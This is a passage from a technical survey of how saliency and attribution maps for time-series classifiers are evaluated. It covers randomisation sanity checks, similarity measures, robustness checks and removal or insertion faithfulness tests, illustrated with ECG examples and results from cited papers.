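| Randomised network | +3 | −1 | −8 | −5 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Trained network, noisy input | +1 | −2 | +7 | −4 | +8 | +0.3 |

Spearman's rank correlation orders the stretches in each map from highest to lowest and compares the ranks. If d is the difference between a stretch's two ranks and n is the number of stretches,

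$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{35}\quad\text{for } n=6$$

When the scores keep their signs, the QRS complex drops from first place to last after randomisation, and each of the other five stretches moves by one place. The squared differences add up to 25 + 5 = 30, so ρ = 0.14. When the signs are removed, only the ST segment and the T wave swap places, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 0.94. The same map therefore passes the randomisation test with signs and fails it if the plotting code takes absolute values first. Maps that multiply a gradient by the input are prone to this, because the height of the signal largely fixes the size of the scores, while the weights determine their sign.

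The noisy recording gives ρ = 0.94 with signs and 0.89 without, so the map is stable either way. But six values are too few to settle the question, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√5, about 0.45. A real test has to average over many recordings and several random draws of the weights.

The label-randomisation test checks whether a map reflects the link between the recordings and their diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new inputs. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test inputs. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an image of a handwritten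 digit, and the digit remained visible in the integrated gradients maps, although the signs of the scores had changed.

This second test requires a full training run and a control, because two networks trained on the correct labels from different random starting weights (different seeds) also produce different maps. If their maps correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.25 with maps from the network that memorised shuffled labels is little evidence that the maps depend on the labels.

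### When a good map should change little

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that maps can remain highly similar after randomisation because of the choice of task, even if the method is sound. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, a random network may respond to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. A trained network should also respond to the digit, because it determines the label. Similar maps are then correct for both networks.

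Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they picked half of the digits at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods. Single heartbeats cut out of an ECG pose the same difficulty as the digits, because the wave is nearly the only thing a map can highlight.

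The cascade also leaves much of the network intact until its last steps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, split the network into trained lower layers and randomised upper layers. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the input, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that part a low score both before and after randomisation.

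Strong activations also tend to remain dominant when random weights replace everything the upper layers learned. Suppose the layers that are still trained respond at least ten times as strongly to the QRS complex as to the T wave, with equally many activations for each. By their theorem, if the QRS complex's total contribution to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the T wave's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

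A third reason is skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated. The network was still computing much the same thing, and the map barely changed.

*TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) presents a method that masks random stretches and channels of the input many times and scores each point by the network's class scores when that point was visible. The paper tests the method on InceptionTime, a convolutional network with skip connections, using one recording of a pen writing a letter. Randomising the network's layers in sequence, from either end, lowered the correlation between the new map and the original. Randomising a single block mostly left the correlation high, but the network also still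 classified the recording correctly. One recording proves little about the method. However, the paper plots whether the prediction was correct beside each correlation, which is worth copying because an unchanged map is a warning sign only if the network's output has changed.

### Why noise helps a map pass

Many versions of the test measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B window by window. If m stands for the mean of the scores in the window, v for their variance, c for the covariance of the two maps, and k₁ and k₂ for two small constants, the value for one window is

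$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\,m_A m_B+k_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2c+k_2}{v_A+v_B+k_2}$$

If the maps are random and independent, their expected covariance is zero, which leaves only the constant k₂ in the numerator of the second factor. For scores between 0 and 1, k₂ is usually 0.0009. With variances of 0.05, the factor is then about 0.0009/0.1009, or 0.009. Since low similarity counts as success, random maps get a nearly perfect result. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, a map with zero covariance minimises the expected SSIM.

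The gradients of deep networks fluctuate much like noise, so they benefit from the same effect. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to compare the randomisation test with a removal test, which replaces the highest-scored patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients at finding patches that mattered to the output. The removal test also has flaws, so it does not settle which ranking is right. The proof about noise does not depend on the removal test, and it supports Binder and colleagues' recommendation to use the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check, never to rank methods that pass.

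Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes for these checks. They also recommend randomising the layers from the input upwards, or comparing only the trained network with a fully random one, so that trained lower layers cannot carry information through.

The first repair, sMPRT (smooth model parameter randomisation test), removes noise from the maps before comparing them. It adds slight noise to the recording N times, averages the N maps for each network and then compares the two averages. The results settled at about N = 50. Similarity rose most for gradient-based methods, which suggests that noise had made their maps look more sensitive to the model than they were. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one image classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. At N = 50, the procedure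 needs 50 times as many maps, and it hides noise that a user of the method would see.

The second repair, eMPRT (efficient model parameter randomisation test), drops the similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into B bins, takes the share p of scores in each bin and computes the entropy ξ, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the original map e to the map ê of the fully random network:

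$$\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{eMPRT}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose 90% of the scores in the original model's map fall into one bin and 10% into another, giving an entropy of 0.325. If the random network's map spreads its scores evenly over ten bins, its entropy is 2.303, and eMPRT is (2.303 − 0.325)/0.325, or about 6.1. A map of random scores has roughly the same entropy for both networks, so its eMPRT is about zero, which removes its unfair advantage.

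For time series, eMPRT can miss a change in where the map is hot, because its formula uses a histogram of the scores, which doesn't record their positions. If the hot region moves from the T wave to the P wave and keeps the same scores, the entropy is unchanged and eMPRT is zero, even though the map now highlights a different wave.

Hedström and colleagues tested the repairs on image data only. They scored the reliability of each version from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results held steady under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the two repairs scored best in all 16 comparisons, but often by a small margin, and no version scored above 0.74. Random scores ranked lower under eMPRT than under the original test, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked even lower. Every method they tried changed to some degree when the weights became random,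 so the test, used as a pass-or-fail check, rejected none of them.

### A similarity measure for sequences

Rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing maps from a trained network and a random one. SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, and the original test scaled each map by its minimum and maximum, which vary almost arbitrarily from method to method. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the root mean square of its scores.

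Rank correlation is an imperfect way to compare activation maps. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, and the zeros all share one rank. If 70% of the points are zero, the correlation depends mainly on which points are above zero. Computing it on the 156 original cells rather than the 5,000 stretched points avoids inflating the sample size, but neighbouring cells are still not independent because their receptive fields overlap. Two unrelated smooth maps can correlate strongly by chance, so random scores with the same smoothing are a better baseline than the standard significance level.

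SSIM accounts for local shape, but its usual window is a square patch of an image. In a grid of time steps and channels, such a patch mixes channels that happen to be listed side by side. A window that slides along time within each channel avoids this. But if the window is much shorter than a heartbeat, SSIM cannot detect a shift in emphasis from one wave to another.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses the time axis to find the alignment of two sequences with the smallest total difference, which it reports as their distance. For the maps (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), DTW aligns the two peaks and gives a distance of zero, while the rank correlation is −0.2. A distance of zero is correct if the maps come from two recordings in which the same wave arrives at different times. But if they come from one recording before and after randomisation, DTW fails to detect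 that the highlighted moment has changed.

For the randomisation test, rank correlation on signed scores is therefore the safer default. DTW belongs in comparisons between recordings.

### Nine methods on time series

*Don't Get Me Wrong*, by Löffler, Lai and colleagues, is the broadest application of these checks to time series. The preprint covers 729 experiments with nine explanation methods and six scores. The 2025 journal version keeps the nine methods and the preprint's six classification datasets, uses five scores and adds a case study on handheld tools. It also found that no method was consistently best.

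The classifiers were a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The datasets included engine noise, household electricity use, pedestrian counts and body movements, and average accuracy ranged from 67% to 96%. For segmentation, in which a network labels every time step, Löffler and colleagues used recordings from a motion sensor on an electric screwdriver. They trained U-Time, a convolutional network, and a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions.

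All six scores have a sign that makes higher values better. The table gives the main results from the preprint.

| Score | What the software computes | Stronger methods | Weaker methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity | minus the mean SSIM over the randomisation cascade | gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | LRP, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |
| Faithfulness (single points) | minus the mean class probability as top-scored points are replaced | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | integrated gradients |
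| Class sensitivity | minus the cosine similarity of the maps for the most and least likely class | Grad-CAM | integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
| Robustness | minus the largest change in the map under small input noise | LRP, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | gradient, LIME, SmoothGrad |
| Stability within a class | minus the mean DTW distance between maps of the same class | Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |
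| Localisation | overlap with the labelled segment | Grad-CAM | most others |

KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, used 1,000 samples per map, as did LIME.

Sampling makes the sanity results for these two methods harder to interpret. Two runs on the same unchanged network give somewhat different maps, and that difference lowers SSIM just as a real response to randomisation would. Computing the original map twice would show how much of the apparent sensitivity is sampling noise. The gradient and LIME score high on sanity and low on robustness, as one would expect from noisy maps.

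Maps of random scores, used as a control, also achieved high sanity for the TCN on FordB, a dataset of engine noise. These maps scored 0.57 on single-point faithfulness. Löffler and colleagues call this relatively high and concluded that the other methods' faithfulness results there were not entirely reliable. A map must pass the sanity test to explain the trained network, but passing is far from sufficient.

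Löffler and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Temporal Importance (TI) replaces individual points, in order of their scores, with the dataset's mean at that time, up to 20% of the values. Temporal Sequence (TS) replaces a connected stretch around the highest-scored point and records how far the class probability falls. Methods generally did better on TI. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM had the best TI scores but comparatively low TS scores. Löffler and colleagues suspect that important points often do not form the single cluster that TS assumes, particularly in FordA and in NATOPS, a dataset of body movements with many channels. Each variant favours maps that match its way of replacing points, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which variant was used.

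Training choices also affected these scores. The team varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, and two penalties on large weights. Mild dropout gave better TI scores than the penalties, while the penalties tended to improve TS. On FordA, the networks' accuracies were within about 1% of one another, but their faithfulness scores differed greatly. The choice between the two convolutional architectures mattered much less than the dataset.

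Localisation needs the most caution. The software keeps the network's predictions at time steps where the map's score exceeds a set fraction of its maximum, then measures how much of the labelled segment they cover. Grad-CAM covered the segments almost perfectly on U-Time, whereas KernelSHAP's scores looked randomly placed. But the metric measures recall, so a map with the same positive score everywhere passes the threshold at every step and does as well as the network's own predictions allow. Grad-CAM's broad, smooth regions have the same advantage over maps that pick out a few points. Agreement with a label also measures plausibility, which is why Löffler and colleagues ask for evidence of faithfulness first.

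No method gave satisfactory maps for the bidirectional LSTM. This fits *What about the Latent Space?*, which reports evidence that saliency scores in recurrent networks fade for time steps far from the output (vanishing saliency).

The six scores correlated little with one another across the experiments. Löffler and colleagues take this as proof that each measures an independent quality. Low correlations would also appear if some of the scores were noisy, so the result justifies computing several scores but does not show that each one is valid.

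### Small changes to the input

The robustness score compares the map M(x) with maps of slightly disturbed copies of the recording and keeps the largest difference:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le a}\;\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|$$

The radius a limits how strong the noise δ may be. Halving every score in a map halves the maximum change, so maps need a common scale before anyone compares methods. The software tries only a limited number of disturbances, so the true maximum may be larger than the one it finds. Even this limited search was slow, and one of Löffler and colleagues' runs hit its time limit of 12 days.

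Mercier and colleagues applied ten disturbances to each of 100 recordings per dataset. The average change in the map was 0.053 for TimeREISE and 0.218 for LIME. Methods that mask whole windows were generally more stable than gradient methods. Ranking the methods by the differences between neighbouring scores gave almost the same order, with the smoothest maps the most robust. Much of the advantage may therefore come from smoothing, which can be applied to any map afterwards. Robustness also doesn't show that a map is informative, since a map that gives every point the same score would be perfectly robust.

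A map can be unstable even when the method is working correctly. The earlier model that outputs the lower of two readings is an example. At (1.00, 1.10), the gradient map is (1, 0), because only the first reading limits the output. A little noise changes the input to (1.15, 1.05), and the map becomes (0, 1). The ranking reverses, although the output rises only from 1.00 to 1.05. Both maps are correct, because the second reading now limits the output. Shapley values against a reference of (0, 0) barely change, from 0.50 each to 0.525 each, because they measure the effect of adding whole readings.

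Three comparisons help to locate the cause:

- If the map changes when the software recomputes it on the same recording and network, the method's sampling is at fault. More samples should reduce the change.
- If the noise changes the network's output substantially, the model is unstable and a faithful map should change too.
- If the output and repeated runs are stable but the map still moves, either the network's local slope has changed, as in the example, or the method exaggerates small differences. Repeating the check with a method that measures larger changes, such as occlusion, shows whether the model's wider dependence on the region has changed.

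Löffler and colleagues mention a further option, which measures the change in the map relative to the change in the network's internal activations.

Moving a recording in time is a stricter check. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same real data in the first, middle or last third of an input otherwise filled with noise. They compared how each explanation method ranked the real data points across the three positions. Over five datasets and three explanation methods, average rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.995 for an LSTM, from −0.06 to 0.63 for a TCN and from −0.20 to 0.45 for a transformer. On ECG data with integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.995 for the LSTM, 0.19 for the TCN and 0.45 for the transformer.

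These differences do not show that LSTM maps are better. If scores fade with distance from the end of the series, later points outrank earlier ones wherever the data are placed, so the correlation is high whatever the network uses. A transformer that receives each time step's position as an input may really process the same beat differently in another place, so the correlations alone cannot distinguish an unstable explanation method from a model that depends on position. Recording the class probability for each placement would be a first step toward telling them apart.

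### Another class, another seed, another method

A map for "arrhythmia" should differ from a map for "normal rhythm". Löffler and colleagues compare the maps for the most and least likely classes, because a model may rightly use the same evidence for two similar classes. In a two-class network whose class scores are exact opposites, a signed gradient map changes sign between classes, so the two maps have a cosine similarity of −1. Taking absolute values turns this into +1, and the maps then appear not to depend on the class. The score must therefore be computed from the same signed maps as the randomisation test.

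Retraining the network with another seed tests something different, because the result is a new model. In the earlier example of an abnormality that shows in two ECG leads, one network may learn to use the first lead and the retrained network the second, with equal accuracy. Faithful maps should then differ. Overwriting the first lead in both networks' inputs, a simple removal test, would show whether their outputs depend on different leads. If both networks respond the same way to every such change and only their maps differ, the explanation method may be at fault.

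Differences between seeds are acceptable when the goal is to explain a particular deployed network, but anyone who uses the map to claim that a wave carries diagnostic information needs the finding to recur across several trained networks. Löffler and colleagues describe a related check from image research that trains two networks on different parts of the data, with a given sample in only one part, and compares their maps for that sample.

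Methods that disagree on one fixed network can all be right if they measure different kinds of change. Methods can also agree because they are mathematically equivalent on that network. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in a network with ReLU layers and no bias terms, one common form of LRP with a zero reference gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same map, because the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input. Agreement among these three methods on such a network therefore counts as only one piece of evidence.

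The same proof makes the sanity results on time series harder to interpret. Integrated gradients passed those tests and LRP often failed, but the tests used this form of LRP and a zero reference for integrated gradients, so the two methods would have had the same result in a network without bias terms. The difference must come from features that break the equality, such as bias terms and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales and shifts activations), or from the software. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on each network rather than assume that a result for LRP carries over.

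## Scoring a map by removing the points it highlights

A removal test checks whether a network's output depends on the points that a map highlights. Neither the randomisation test nor a check under noise can establish this. The removal test overwrites the highest-scored points in a recording and measures how the output changes. It needs no retraining and no known correct explanation. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) calls it the most popular way to estimate faithfulness.

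For a classifier, the usual steps are:

1. Compute the map for one recording and one class, and record the network's probability for that class.
2. Rank the points from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Overwrite the first few per cent of the ranking with a replacement value, such as the recording's mean.
4. Run the network on the altered recording and record the new probability.
5. Overwrite the next few per cent as well, and repeat up to a fixed share of the recording.
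6. Plot the probability against the share overwritten.

The result is the MoRF curve (most relevant first). Ranking from lowest to highest in step 2 gives the LeRF curve (least relevant first). If the map is faithful, the MoRF curve should fall early and the LeRF curve should stay high. The ranking comes from the original recording, and the software does not recompute the map as it removes points.

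Baer and colleagues trace the procedure to Samek and colleagues, who overwrote pixels in photographs. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, were the first to apply it to time series. They changed the top tenth of the points at once, rather than drawing a curve, and measured the loss of test accuracy. They also changed the same number of points chosen by a random map, expecting a smaller loss than with the real maps. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy over ten datasets for two of their four ways of changing points. "Inverse" subtracts each value from the maximum, and "mean" flattens a short stretch after each high-scored point.

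| Map | Small CNN, inverse | Small CNN, mean | ResNet, inverse | ResNet, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| LRP | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Inverting the values of points highlighted by random maps hurt the small convolutional network (CNN) as much as inverting those highlighted by gradient maps, and more than inverting those highlighted by LRP maps. A loss of 0.45 is not impressive compared with the bottom row.

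### Why one curve misleads

*Perturbation Effect* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2022) shows on time series that a score based only on removing relevant points is misleading. Some replacement values degrade the model's output wherever they are placed, because the altered series no longer resembles the training data. Comparing the two removal orders reveals this problem. The made-up example below tests one map with a mild and a harsh replacement value.

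| Share overwritten | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeRF, mild | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.928 |
| MoRF, mild | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| LeRF, harsh | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.110 |
| MoRF, harsh | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.090 |

Judged by the MoRF curve alone, the harsh replacement gives the better result, 0.09 against 0.40. But the probability collapses just as fast when the software overwrites the points that the map calls irrelevant. The degradation score captures this by averaging the gap between the curves over the m steps:

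$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\text{LeRF}_i-\text{MoRF}_i\big)$$

For the mild replacement, the gaps are 0.25, 0.44, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.70, which sum to 2.64, so the score is 2.64/5 = 0.528. For the harsh replacement, the score is 0.02. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the map ranks the points roughly backwards. A MoRF curve cannot show this, because it falls slowly for both reversed and useless maps.

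Random maps have an expected degradation score of zero with any replacement value, because each random order is as likely as its reverse. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the score needs no random map for comparison. That holds for the average, but a single random map can get a high score by chance, especially if it is smooth. Random maps are therefore still useful for showing how far from zero a score must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

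The 2025 study gives early steps more weight because a good map should rank the most important points first. With five steps, the weights are in the ratio 125 : 64 : 27 : 8 : 1. In the mild example, the gap opens late, so the weighted score is only 0.36. A second measure, the perturbation effect size, captures consistency across recordings as the share with a positive weighted score minus the share with a negative one. If 80 of 100 recordings have positive scores and 20 have negative scores, the effect size is 0.6.

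Šimić and colleagues then combine the two measures into one index, their harmonic mean. For measures of 0.36 and 0.6, the index is 0.45. The formula uses absolute values when both measures have the same sign. A map that consistently ranks points backwards therefore gets the same index as one that ranks them correctly, so any table of the index should also show the signs of the two measures.

### Adding points back

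The deletion area is the area under the MoRF curve, and lower is better. The insertion area is the area under the curve obtained by starting from a fully overwritten series and restoring the highest-ranked points first, so higher is better. Many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

Insertion largely repeats LeRF removal. *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, points out that the two tests keep the same regions at complementary fractions. For example, restoring the highest-ranked 30% of points gives the same series as overwriting the lowest-ranked 70%. If both tests use the same replacement value and cover the whole range, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve in reverse, and insertion minus deletion equals the degradation score. The tests differ if the software stops halfway, because insertion then keeps at most the highest-ranked half of the points, while LeRF removal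 keeps at least that half.

The two halves of the range correspond to different meanings of "important". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, uses two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after removing the top features, which measures whether they are necessary. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the top features remain, so a low value is better. In the earlier model that outputs the lower of two readings, each reading is necessary but neither is sufficient. In a model that outputs the higher of two equal readings, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so the MoRF curve stays flat at the first step even if the map is perfect.

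Time series often contain such duplicates, for instance ten heartbeats with the same abnormality. *TimeSliver* (2026) therefore prefers to add points from best to worst, arguing that the discriminative information is often spread over many time steps. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) objects more generally that removal tests assume a unique set of important features, which may not exist.

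Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) made the broadest use of insertion on time series in *Time to Focus*. They trained a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on six datasets and compared 12 explanation methods on 100 test recordings from each. Starting from a series of zeros, they restored points in order of their scores until the network gave its original prediction for 90% of the recordings. The table shows the percentage of points this took (lower is better).

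| Method | ECG5000 | FordA | FaceDetection | UWaveGesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 6 | 44 | 25 | 26 |
| Guided backpropagation | 13 | 33 | 2 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 11 | 70 | 63 | 12 |
| KernelSHAP | 8 | 90 | 70 | 16 |
| Gradient | 32 | 88 | 48 | 20 |
| Dynamask | 18 | 50 | 100 | 61 |

Feature ablation is occlusion applied to one point at a time. Dynamask learns a mask whose values are pushed towards 0 or 1, so many points are nearly tied and hard to rank. Its poor results therefore partly reflect a mismatch with the test. Grad-CAM maps with many zeros have ties among their lowest-ranked points. If the sorting software breaks these ties from left to right, a LeRF curve will mostly measure the effect of overwriting the start of the recording. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

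Guided backpropagation scored best on FordA and FaceDetection, although its maps changed little when the network's upper layers were randomized. Binder and colleagues had found the same conflict between removal and randomization tests on photographs.

On a sixth dataset, of sensor readings with single-point anomalies, all 12 methods reached 90% agreement with 1% of the points. One possible reason is that the network already classifies a series of zeros as normal, like most of the recordings. Reporting the agreement before any point is restored would show whether this is the reason. A comparison with a random map is also needed to tell whether the high figures, such as the 90% of points needed on FordA, are better than chance.

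### Predicting the size of the change

Removal curves depend only on the order of the points. Infidelity also tests the size of the scores. The software subtracts a random disturbance I from the recording, uses the map M to predict how far the output will fall, and compares this with the actual fall:

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\Big(\sum_t I_t M_t-\big(F(x)-F(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose two points have scores of 3 and 1, and the disturbance lowers them by 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted fall in the output is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the output really falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.04. Doubling every score would leave the removal curves unchanged but raise this error to 0.81, so infidelity makes sense only for raw scores, before any rescaling for display.

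In *Time to Focus*, the worst method's infidelity was on average only 7.2% above the best one's, while the values ranged from about 0.001 on one dataset to more than 11 on another. A useful control would be a map of zeros, whose infidelity is the mean squared change in the output. If a method's infidelity is no lower than that, its scores don't help predict the change. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists several related metrics in its catalogue. Sensitivity-n, for example, changes subsets of a fixed size and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in output, which removes the dependence on scale.

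### Choices that favour some methods

Software can overwrite points one at a time or in contiguous blocks, and *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) tried both. Suppose a network relies on one sharp spike at point 50 of a recording. A precise map marks only that point, and a smooth map marks points 41 to 60 equally. Overwriting one point at a time removes the spike at the first step with the precise map, but takes about ten steps on average with the smooth one. Overwriting blocks of 20 points removes the spike at the first step with either map. The precise map may even do worse if it also gives another block a uniform score of 0.1, because a single score of 1 averages to only 0.05 over 20 points.

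The 2025 study by Šimić and colleagues fits this reasoning. It covers five single-channel datasets, five architectures with five trained networks each, 12 explanation methods, 23 replacement procedures and two block sizes. Feature ablation ranked first overall and integrated gradients second, while KernelSHAP and LIME ranked only a little above random maps. On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM came close to feature ablation with blocks of 2.5% of the series and overtook it with blocks of 10%. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's blurrier maps capture large regions better. Larger blocks also lowered the best achievable index for most replacement procedures.

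*Signal or noise?* reports a very different result for Grad-CAM on ECGs. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Overwriting the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest cut AUROC to about 0.50, the level of guessing, while overwriting the 30% that Grad-CAM ranked highest left it at 0.92. SmoothGrad may have found the evidence more precisely. The overwriting itself may also have disrupted the classifier, because changing thousands of scattered points introduces jumps all over an ECG, whereas changing Grad-CAM's broad regions leaves long stretches intact. Testing random maps with equally scattered points would help to separate the two explanations.

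Step size and stopping point vary widely. *Sea-Net* (2026) removes 1% at a time up to 10%, and *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) removes 5% at a time up to 50%, which takes ten calls to the model. Šimić and colleagues stop at half, so that the two orders together cover every point once. With steps of 2.5%, this takes 40 calls per recording. If removal continued to 100%, both curves would end at the same fully overwritten series, and the last steps would add almost nothing to the gap. Scores from papers with different stopping points are not comparable. In the mild example above, stopping after two steps gives a degradation score of 0.345 instead of 0.528.

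The curve should follow the class the map explains, normally the predicted class. Following the true class mixes the map's faithfulness with the network's accuracy. If the network has mistaken an arrhythmia for a normal rhythm, overwriting the points behind that mistake may raise the probability of the true class. Test accuracy, which Schlegel and colleagues used, has a similar weakness, because it cannot fall on a recording the network already gets wrong.

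When the network is very confident, its probabilities barely change even if much of the evidence is removed. Suppose the logits of two classes, which are their scores before the softmax function, differ by 8. Overwriting a wave that accounts for half of this difference only lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.982. *Sea-Net* avoids this problem by measuring the fall in the predicted class's logit. But logits have no fixed range, so a few recordings with large values can dominate the average, and the degradation score is no longer limited to between −1 and 1. The paper bases its claims about interpretation on data with planted features instead.

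The effect of LeRF removal also depends on whether the ranking uses signed scores or absolute values. With signed scores, LeRF first removes the evidence against the class, so the probability may rise. With absolute values, it first removes the points that matter least in either direction. *TimeSliver* tests negative scores separately by masking the most negative 2% and 5% of time points and checking whether the class probability rises.

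In recordings with several channels, the software can overwrite one channel at a time or all of them together. For a three-channel motion recording, Šimić and colleagues cut each channel into blocks and ranked the blocks across all channels. This puts CAM and Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because they give every channel the same score. Overwriting all channels at once removes that disadvantage, but then the test doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right channel.

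Most removal tests are cumulative, so each step adds to the damage from earlier ones. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, note that this confounds the effects of the groups of points removed. They overwrite each group alone and compute a coefficient called SaCo by comparing every pair of groups. The difference between a pair's scores is added if the group with the higher score has the larger effect and subtracted if it doesn't, and the total is divided by the sum of all the differences. For example, if three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and effects of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, two pairs are in the right order, with differences of 0.3 and 0.5, and one is reversed, with a difference of 0.2. The coefficient is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6. This method isolates each group's effect but misses duplicates, because overwriting only one of two interchangeable heartbeats has no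 effect.

Explanation methods that work by removal, such as feature ablation, have an advantage in the removal test because it scores maps in almost the same way that these methods make them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such a method should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion when the test measures changes in probability. It suggests that counting changes in the predicted class instead may weaken the advantage.

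However, the bound fails when inputs are duplicates. For example, the output max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃ is 1.1 when all three inputs are 1. If removing an input sets it to zero, removing x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, so feature ablation ranks x₃ first. Removing x₃ and then the other two takes the output from 1.1 to 1.0, 1.0 and 0. Removing x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order takes it from 1.1 to 1.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives a smaller area.

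The explanation method and the removal test can also miss the same thing. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) built recordings in which the informative segment had a value of zero, and occlusion with zeros failed to find it. A removal test with zeros would not have detected the failure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises image maps directly for insertion minus deletion, so a high score on that metric mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

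### Removal tests for forecasts

A forecaster has no class probability, so the test measures how far the forecast moves. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) averages the change over several removal fractions and over all H future steps. *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups* (2024) uses the same score with absolute values. With K removal fractions k,

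$$\text{AOPCR}=\frac{1}{KH}\sum_{k}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big|F_h(x)-F_h(x_{\setminus k})\big|$$

where the last term is the forecast after overwriting the top k per cent of inputs. The absolute value matters. If overwriting a stretch raises tomorrow's forecast by 2 and lowers the next day's by 2, the signed changes cancel, although the forecast clearly depends on that stretch.

Here too, the highlighted inputs can be necessary for a model's output without being sufficient to reproduce it. *PatchDecomp* (2026) presents a forecaster whose explanation divides its output among patches of the input. On five market datasets, overwriting the top patches changed the forecast more than overwriting random ones. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) also tested whether the top inputs alone were enough, using the same number of inputs for each method. On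 two of that paper's three datasets, PatchDecomp's top inputs often failed to reproduce its forecasts. The two papers used different data, so the results do not contradict each other.

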